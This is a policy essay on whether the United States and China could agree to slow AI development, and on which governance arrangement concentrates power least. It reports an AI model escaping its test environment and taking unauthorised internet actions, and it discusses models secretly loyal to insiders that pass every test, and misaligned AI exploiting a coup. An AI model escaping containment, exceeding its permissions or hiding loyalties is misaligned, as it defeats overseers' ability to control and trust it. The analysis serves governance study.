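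China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992, nearly thirty years after its first nuclear test, when membership confirmed its right to keep its weapons. India objected on similar grounds and never joined. The treaty is therefore a good model for bringing in countries that are far behind in AI, but a poor one for a deal under which China would stay behind the United States.

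### What the AI companies asked for

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown. Singer warns that researchers do not yet know which of these tools are technically possible.

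Dario Amodei went further in September and called on the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. He suggested placing outside evaluators in the companies, with access to unreleased models, logs and internal messages. In a second essay in November, he proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

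The September appeal failed to persuade either government. Leicht and Singer report that Trump showed no interest and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks that the Chinese reply reflected fear of American containment more than a settled view of the risk, and that China's position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic danger in their own models.

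Some American legislators want much more than the companies do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed traits that might lead to it, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Even if the bill became law, it would bind only the United States, so it would be closer to a one-sided pause than to a treaty.

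### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China had already made one small agreement about AI. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not an AI system, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Official talks on AI safety then lapsed for about two years. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said he and Xi had agreed to restart them, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

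Two days before Xi arrived in Washington in September, Trump told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The visit still produced an agreement, confirmed by both governments, to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the dialogue is less ambitious than its name suggests.

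Nobody has said publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, writes that the channel may amount to little more than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier answering each other's calls.

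The timing especially troubles Prescott. In the week of the summit, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Trump nevertheless wrote after the meetings that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too. Some advocates of a halt hope that a near miss will persuade governments to act, but these incidents did not lead either president to propose a limit.

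Three days before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

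On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account of the meeting contains no specific safety mechanism.

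The one concrete result Bessent later gave, as quoted by AsiaOne, was that the presidents had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. That would extend the Lima agreement well beyond nuclear weapons, but he described no way of checking it, and governments would find it much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs. At his own press conference, Trump offered few results beyond a joint statement, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (Ordoñez, 2026).

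An emergency channel and a regular dialogue are among the early steps in MIRI's gradual route to a treaty. The two governments have not taken the steps that would make binding limits possible, such as counting chips together, exchanging information about large training runs or holding trial inspections. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What Washington would want

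Trump's officials have been most consistent in rejecting a world regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

These statements would rule out Baruch's kind of authority and probably MIRI's technical body. They leave more room for Plan A, which has no world regulator. But Trump also objects to slowing AI at all. He told the United Nations that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", and no change in an agreement's structure would remove that objection.

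A later president might be more willing, but a formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests that the United States had helped to negotiate. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. China would have to consider that risk before it moved its chips or opened its data centres to inspection.

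### Whether pressure could bring China to a deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement to slow AI if it would be left permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Restricting the supply of chips is the obvious means, since the United States and its allies control most of it.

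History generally supports the claim that a country in second place will resist a treaty that keeps it there, although a rising power may accept an inferior position for some years if it gets something valuable in return. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces had become roughly equal. Fifty years earlier, Japan had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, at a ratio of three to five in the largest warships. In exchange, the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan came to resent the ratio, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits by the end of 1936.

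This is a problem for Plan A, under which China would still have much less computing power than the United States in 2040. MIRI's draft would also leave China with fewer chips, but neither country could use its chips to train more advanced models, so the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead and China the chance to catch up.

The case for using pressure is weaker because China can retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. In Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now*, Zichen Wang, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, says that China's controls on these exports have balanced America's leverage over chips and created "a form of mutual deterrence".

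China has also been buying few of the American chips it is still allowed to have. The best of these is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese orders had been scarce because the country was trying to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. If he is right, a chip embargo would still hurt, but each year of restrictions gives China more reason to develop its own chips and makes the threat of an embargo less effective.

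A threat also works only if the other side believes an agreement would end it. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect Washington to tighten its controls further in any case. The restrictions of 16 November probably strengthened that expectation, since they came just before a summit and without a public offer to lift them in return for limits on AI.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, disagrees with Salib's whole approach. She would keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that preventing extinction does not become something to bargain over. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that such talks could be another attempt to hold back the country's technology, and using chip restrictions as pressure would seem to confirm that warning. But separate talks would leave American negotiators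 with little to offer, because the restrictions are what China most wants removed. A public offer to relax them in stages, as inspectors confirmed China's compliance, would be more promising than a threat alone, though supporters of an American lead would strongly oppose it.

### Whether China sees a need for one

China's official position is more favorable to international rules than America's. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Two months later, his foreign ministry rejected the companies' call to slow down. China can consistently support common standards and reject a slowdown, because the standards would give it more influence over AI without limiting how fast its companies develop it.

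CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* acknowledges that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue, but rates its willingness to make and keep serious safety commitments as low. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) similarly describes Beijing as concentrating on its long-term strength instead of seeking breakthroughs with Trump. A government that expects its position to improve has a reason to wait, much as Stalin did in 1946.

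The Cold War precedents that appeal to Americans may put off Chinese officials. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers took to build nuclear cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. One remark is weak evidence of official policy, but it suggests that negotiators might do better to stress what China would gain than to present Cold War arms control as a success.

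A more hopeful possibility is that China is not trying very hard to build superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race between the US and China began largely as a Western fiction, and that the real race to human-level AI is among companies that are mainly American. If so, China would give up less by signing a ban than Americans assume. But it would also feel less urgency about signing, and could reasonably answer that the companies creating the danger should stop first.

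Gewirtz and Sheehan's *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) concluded before the September summit that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that they also discuss slowing down, how to define urgent safety concerns, and how to share research. Talks about a slowdown would show whether Chinese officials object to any slowdown or mainly to one designed in Washington.

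### What other countries would gain or lose

Even if the two largest powers agreed, other governments would still have to decide whether to sign. The table lists the likely effects of a deal like MIRI's or Plan A's.

| Countries | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Influence, because the controls depend on their factories | Sales, if the agreement caps chip production or restricts customers |
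| France, Britain and others with AI companies of their own | Protection from a race that they cannot stop | Any chance of reaching the frontier independently |
| India | Better access to chips and models | Freedom to develop AI on its own terms |
| Countries with little AI industry | Safety and, under Plan A, data centres and a share of the wealth | The ability to play the two powers against each other |

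Competition between the United States and China benefits many smaller countries, since both powers want them as customers and allies. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, in July 2026 alone. The United States promotes its own chips and models to friendly governments. If the two powers set a common pace for AI development and decided together who could buy chips, other countries could not turn to a rival supplier for better terms.

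Governments asked to accept second-class status in AI would also remember the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members without nuclear weapons think the five nuclear powers never kept their promise to disarm. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no country that has them joined it. These governments would therefore have good reason to demand fixed shares of computing power, with dates, in the text of any AI agreement.

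## Which arrangement concentrates power least

Guaranteed shares of computing power would protect smaller countries only if nobody could seize or monopolise the most capable AI systems. Every arrangement leaves somebody in charge of those systems. An unregulated race would leave them with whichever companies and governments came out ahead. A single international project would put its directors and member states in charge. If many developers worked under a common ceiling, the governments that set the ceiling would be in charge. Opponents of a global regime tend to compare its distribution of power with today's, while supporters compare it with the one they expect a race to produce.

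### An unregulated race

MIRI believes a race carries more risk of tyranny than its treaty does because of who would control the first superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build it, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the world's most powerful technology. A treaty that prevented this would leave time to create institutions able to govern superintelligence.

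But MIRI doubts that the company could align it, and a superintelligence that its makers could not control would not make them dictators. People who share MIRI's pessimism should therefore expect a race to be more likely to end in extinction than in tyranny. Optimists about alignment have more reason to worry about who would control the superintelligence.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) explains how a small group could turn advanced AI into political control. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners lost their bid for power within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

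- A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only them, so nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.
- The leaders of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It might pass every test, go into service in the armed forces and act only when the moment came.
- A few insiders could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons, while everyone else had weaker ones.

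A joint project or a licensed company could produce the same dangers. A race makes them worse because developers have commercial and military reasons for secrecy, and governments that fear falling behind have less time to test what they buy.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would also help a misaligned AI take over. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the means of seizing power, and they could hardly recruit many people to supervise it while keeping the plot secret. If so, measures against coups would also lower the risk from AI itself.

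Power could also concentrate without a coup. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander imagines one company winning the AI market as Google won the search market, but also collecting the income that workers now earn. Its government would eventually want a share of that power. The two might merge gradually, or one might seize the other by force, and ordinary people would have little influence in either case.

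All this assumes that one developer gets well ahead. At the end of 2025, no company was close to a monopoly on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each used at least a third as much as OpenAI. If AI research never speeds up enough to turn a small lead into a large one, competition between these companies may limit their power fairly well, as the normal-technology view would suggest.

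### One joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would end the race by leaving only one developer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. The consortium would develop advanced AI in one highly secure facility. Its members would jointly support the project, share its benefits and ban such work everywhere else. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

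Without competitors, the consortium could delay a model for years if its researchers were unsure of it. No company or country could use a private lead to dominate the others. But the proposal deliberately leaves open how to enforce the ban and how to make it politically possible, so its case for safety depends on institutions that others would have to design.

A later, multi-sovereign proposal describes that design in more detail. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power used for frontier AI in a few facilities, and its members would share the technologies that its AI systems invented. Other laboratories could do research only below a computing threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved. The organisation could use its most advanced models only for listed purposes, such as safety research and defence against cyberattacks. As the situation stabilised, countries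 would regain control of more computing power, under quotas that took account of population and need.

The organisation would be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries created after the Second World War. A strong executive would make decisions quickly, but some decisions would need the consent of the member governments, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could also switch off the computers without the organisation's consent. If that failed, a country could bomb the facilities, which would be built far from cities for this reason.

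The proposal's main argument is that equal AI models would not end the rivalry between countries. A government could still gain an advantage by automating its army, factories and civil service faster than its neighbours. People slow such systems down, so competition would reward governments for removing people from decisions. Governments have treated citizens relatively well partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service. Rulers with another source of income, as in some oil states, can treat citizens worse. One organisation that monitored how countries used AI could reduce the pressure to automate, but it would have to supervise a large part of economic life.

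Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Davidson, examined the case for merging American and allied developers. They found the effects on racing and security unclear. A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another but might frighten China into speeding up, and a single project would be easier to guard but more tempting to attack. They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have a reason to sell good models widely and cheaply, and each can expose or oppose an abuse by another. A single project would have less reason to share its best models, and its staff and the government might become hard to tell apart. They leaned against a merger mainly for this reason, though with considerable uncertainty.

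Including China would avoid frightening it into a race, but it would leave no independent developer able to check what the project was doing. If the project's main model had a secret loyalty, every member might install it in its ministries and armed forces at once. Having only one or two AI facilities would also be a weakness, because each would be a large prize for its host country, unlike the scattered nuclear plants of the 1946 American plan.

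A joint project does not have to be exclusive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized powers build frontier models together, to protect their sovereignty and avoid depending on the United States and China. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Five per cent of the world's stock in May 2026 would be a million H100-equivalents, about as much as Meta's frontier laboratory was using a few months earlier. Europe could therefore support one large developer only by taking chips from nearly everything else, so it would need partners. Such a partnership would spread power more than an exclusive project because it would add a competitor, but it would do nothing to stop a race.

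Even a halt may only postpone the question of who should run a global AI project, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty to impose a halt, list a globally monitored AI project among the conditions that might have to exist before governments lifted the restrictions.

### Many developers under a common ceiling

Plan A tries to prevent a winner-takes-all race without creating a single winner in advance. It forecasts that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. At least five companies, all American or American-owned, already met that standard at the end of 2025, so the larger change would be the spread to other countries. If the leader is one of the ten, it would have at most 31% of their combined computing power (1 ÷ 3.25). Because companies would have to publish their research and would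 all face the same ceiling, their models should be about equally good.

The forecast leaves the balance between countries largely open. It would allow one country to have 94% of the group's computing power, if eight of the ten companies were there and each was as large as the leader, and two other countries had one small company each. Plan A's forecast for 2040 is far more even, with almost half of the world's computing power outside the United States and China. But Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". With that much computing power, they might still bargain effectively if they acted together, but this is much harder for dozens of governments than for two.

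A shared ceiling on models would also not keep countries equally strong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two started equal, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years ((2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). To address the rivalry described in the multi-sovereign proposal, Plan A would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. This would extend control from chips to factories.

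Foreign AI companies would protect users from censorship only if those users could access their services. Alexander points out that when the United States tells foreign companies to block American users, they usually comply. A determined user could evade the block, but most people would not. Having ten developers in several countries would therefore protect better against one company controlling AI than against a government controlling which AI its citizens may use.

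Séb Krier objected that Plan A would give governments too much power. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers that an American president can already take control of a company's work under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block a model's release. Monitoring would also let the public and foreign governments see what only the American government can see now. A reader replied that a president who uses the existing powers loses political support and may lose in court. The reader is right that these obstacles weaken the powers. Permanent monitoring equipment would reduce the obstacles, while published research would make at least some abuses easier to notice.

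Plan A would eventually hand control of nuclear weapons to AI systems, partly to keep a leader from using the weapons in a coup. This would be an excellent defence if the systems were loyal to the constitution, but it would help someone seize power if that person had secretly made the systems loyal to them. The handover therefore needs proof of whom the systems would obey in a crisis, as well as proof that they would not rebel on their own.

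### The nearby version that keeps the power

A reader of the main critique of Plan A argued that no plan short of a shutdown can avoid concentrating power. Any plan that handles the dangers of AI while spreading control has an otherwise identical version in which the people carrying it out keep control for themselves, and they would always prefer that version. Examples are Plan A without its privacy rule and the ban on open-weight models without the duty to publish research.

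The reader thought that having several governments in charge would not necessarily help, because they could bargain among themselves at everyone else's expense, just as several misaligned AI systems might make a deal that leaves humans out. Voters could insist on the better version, but the reader was very pessimistic that they would.

Kokotajlo replied that concentration is a matter of degree, and that a group of governments would be much less bad than one global dictator. Some of those governments would still be real democracies, he argued, because transparency would have helped to prevent power grabs. He agreed that advanced AI concentrates power by default and that resisting this will be very hard, but he thinks Plan A does about as well as any available plan, except perhaps a full shutdown. His critic then questioned whether democracies other than the United States would have any real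 influence, since China would object to being outvoted.

The objection shows that those in charge would have a motive to drop the inconvenient terms, but whether they could depends on how many others' cooperation they needed. The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because a race would leave it behind. China would have the same reason to resist any version that gave America control, but not to defend the privacy of Americans or the rights of Brazil. The terms most at risk are therefore those that protect people outside the two governments.

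Outsiders have the most influence before an agreement begins. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could refuse to take part in chip controls until the agreement guaranteed publication, privacy and shares of computing power, and could keep the right to withdraw if a member abandoned those terms. Legislatures could make the same demands before approving funding. This influence would shrink once the United States and China had chip factories that did not depend on foreign equipment, so receiving a share of power at the start is worth much more than a promise to spread it later.

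### Adding up the risks

A choice between the arrangements has to count catastrophe and tyranny together. Let C be the chance that AI causes extinction or escapes human control for good. Let T be the chance that people survive and stay in control of AI, but under a tyranny that nobody can remove. If w is how bad such a tyranny would be compared with extinction, the total risk of an arrangement is

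C + w × T

The table sets w at 1, so that the two outcomes count as equally bad.

Its numbers are purely illustrative, and each cell gives C + T in percentage points.

| Assumptions | Race | Joint project | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard and inspections work well | 30 + 15 = 45 | 12 + 15 = 27 | 15 + 8 = 23 |
| Alignment is easy | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Alignment is very hard and developers often evade the ceiling | 70 + 10 = 80 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 50 + 8 = 58 |

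A different arrangement does best in each row. Under the first set of assumptions, the common ceiling does best because it carries much less risk of tyranny than a joint project and only slightly more risk of catastrophe. The two arrangements are equal when 15 + 8w = 12 + 15w, or when w is about 0.43, so someone who thought a permanent tyranny less than 43% as bad as extinction would choose the joint project.

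In the second row, the race is the safest arrangement by only one percentage point. If its risk of tyranny were 7% instead of 5%, because one company or government was likely to pull ahead, the common ceiling would be safer even with easy alignment. In the third row, the joint project's risk of tyranny could rise from 20% to almost 28% before the common ceiling became the better choice.

These totals assume that each arrangement lasts. Suppose the common ceiling in the first row might collapse, and the computing power built up in the meantime would then raise the total risk to 50%, higher than if the race had never stopped. If the chance of collapse is q, the total risk in percent is 23 × (1 − q) + 50 × q. The ceiling is still less risky than the race unless q is above 81%, but once q passes 15%, it is riskier than a joint project that is certain to last. A looser arrangement that is easier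 to leave can therefore be worse overall, even if it is better while it lasts.

Krier, as quoted by thezvi, thinks that reactions to such proposals depend mostly on whether people most fear AI systems, companies or governments. The table supports part of this, since changing the risk of tyranny can reverse the answer. But changing the risk from AI can also reverse it, and thezvi argues that much of the dispute depends on whether superintelligence is near. So people who agree entirely about governments may still disagree about a treaty.

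### Who can switch off the chips

How an arrangement divides the power to stop AI may matter as much as the number of developers. Buterin has proposed a switch that would stop either every industrial AI chip or none. In comments quoted by thezvi, he considers Plan A's threat of mutual destruction a big improvement on switches that let their holders exempt themselves, because under Plan A any of a few governments could trigger a worldwide shortage of computing power but none could easily keep its own. A switch that worked on one data centre at a time would be more useful for routine enforcement, but it would also make it easier for a government to silence a newspaper or an opposition party.

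Designers also have to choose how many parties must agree to use the switch. Suppose ten countries each hold a key. When a project becomes dangerous, each has a 50% chance of being willing to stop it. At other times, each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse the switch, perhaps for blackmail. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Keys needed | Chance that a dangerous project continues | Chance of an abusive shutdown |
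|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 7% |
| 6 | 62% | 0.01% |

Countries seldom decide independently, and keys held by countries that depend on the same ally add little protection. This weakens the case for requiring three keys out of ten, the 30% suggested in the multi-sovereign proposal, which otherwise looks like a good compromise. If five of the ten countries always followed the United States and five always followed China, either bloc could use the switch by itself. A dangerous project would then continue 25% of the time, and the chance of an abusive shutdown would be 19%.

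Stopping a project should also be easier than starting one. MIRI's draft lets either country's inspectors refuse a medium-sized training run. A veto works less well for punishing a suspected cheater, because the accused country would use it to block the punishment. A shutdown comes too late if the people in charge have already used the AI to take over an army or copied it elsewhere.

### Narrow mandates, courts and public reporting

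Scher and colleagues suggest limiting any new agency's powers, putting those powers under the control of several countries, and making their use transparent. They point out that the United States already has similar powers, such as nuclear inspections and export controls. But their examples also include the government's extensive surveillance of its own citizens, which many people regard as an abuse.

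A narrow mandate works best when outsiders can tell whether an agency has exceeded it. An agency allowed only to count chips and measure training runs has no reason to keep records of what users ask, so finding such records would show that it had exceeded its mandate. An agency allowed to restrict any research leading towards superintelligence has much more discretion, and one allowed to build "defences" with the world's best AI could easily end up with weapons. The research ban in MIRI's draft and the joint project's defensive work therefore need closer supervision than a chip register does.

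Courts can enforce a mandate if the people affected have the right to sue. The European Coal and Steel Community's court let companies as well as governments challenge the executive's decisions. A similar court for AI could hear cases from developers whose chips had been switched off or scientists whose work had been banned. It would still depend on governments to obey its judgments, and could do little for someone in China if the Chinese government ignored them. Courts also move slowly compared with a coup, so they are better at stopping small abuses from growing than at ending a large one.

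Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend protections aimed more directly at coups. They say developers should train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups so that no insider has exclusive access. They also say governments should buy AI for their armed forces and other critical systems from more than one supplier. Buying from several suppliers would be easy under a common ceiling with ten developers. A joint project would have to maintain separate teams and models to make that possible, and would lose some of the simplicity that made a single project attractive.

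Public reporting would help with nearly all of these safeguards. An agency could report every inspection, refusal and shutdown publicly, with a delay for real secrets, and developers could publish the instructions that tell their models whom to obey. Plan A's research transparency would go much further. But only AI systems could examine all the training data, so an auditor checking a model for a secret loyalty would have to rely on them. Those systems should come from a different developer than the model.

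Reporting warns people but doesn't give them the means to act, so it would protect them most where a legislature could cut off an agency's money, a court could suspend an order or another country could refuse to supply chips. Of the three arrangements, the common ceiling leaves the most institutions and countries with independent power to intervene. An exclusive project would have to create independent bodies within its own institutions. In a race, bodies with this power might still exist but learn what had happened too late to use it.
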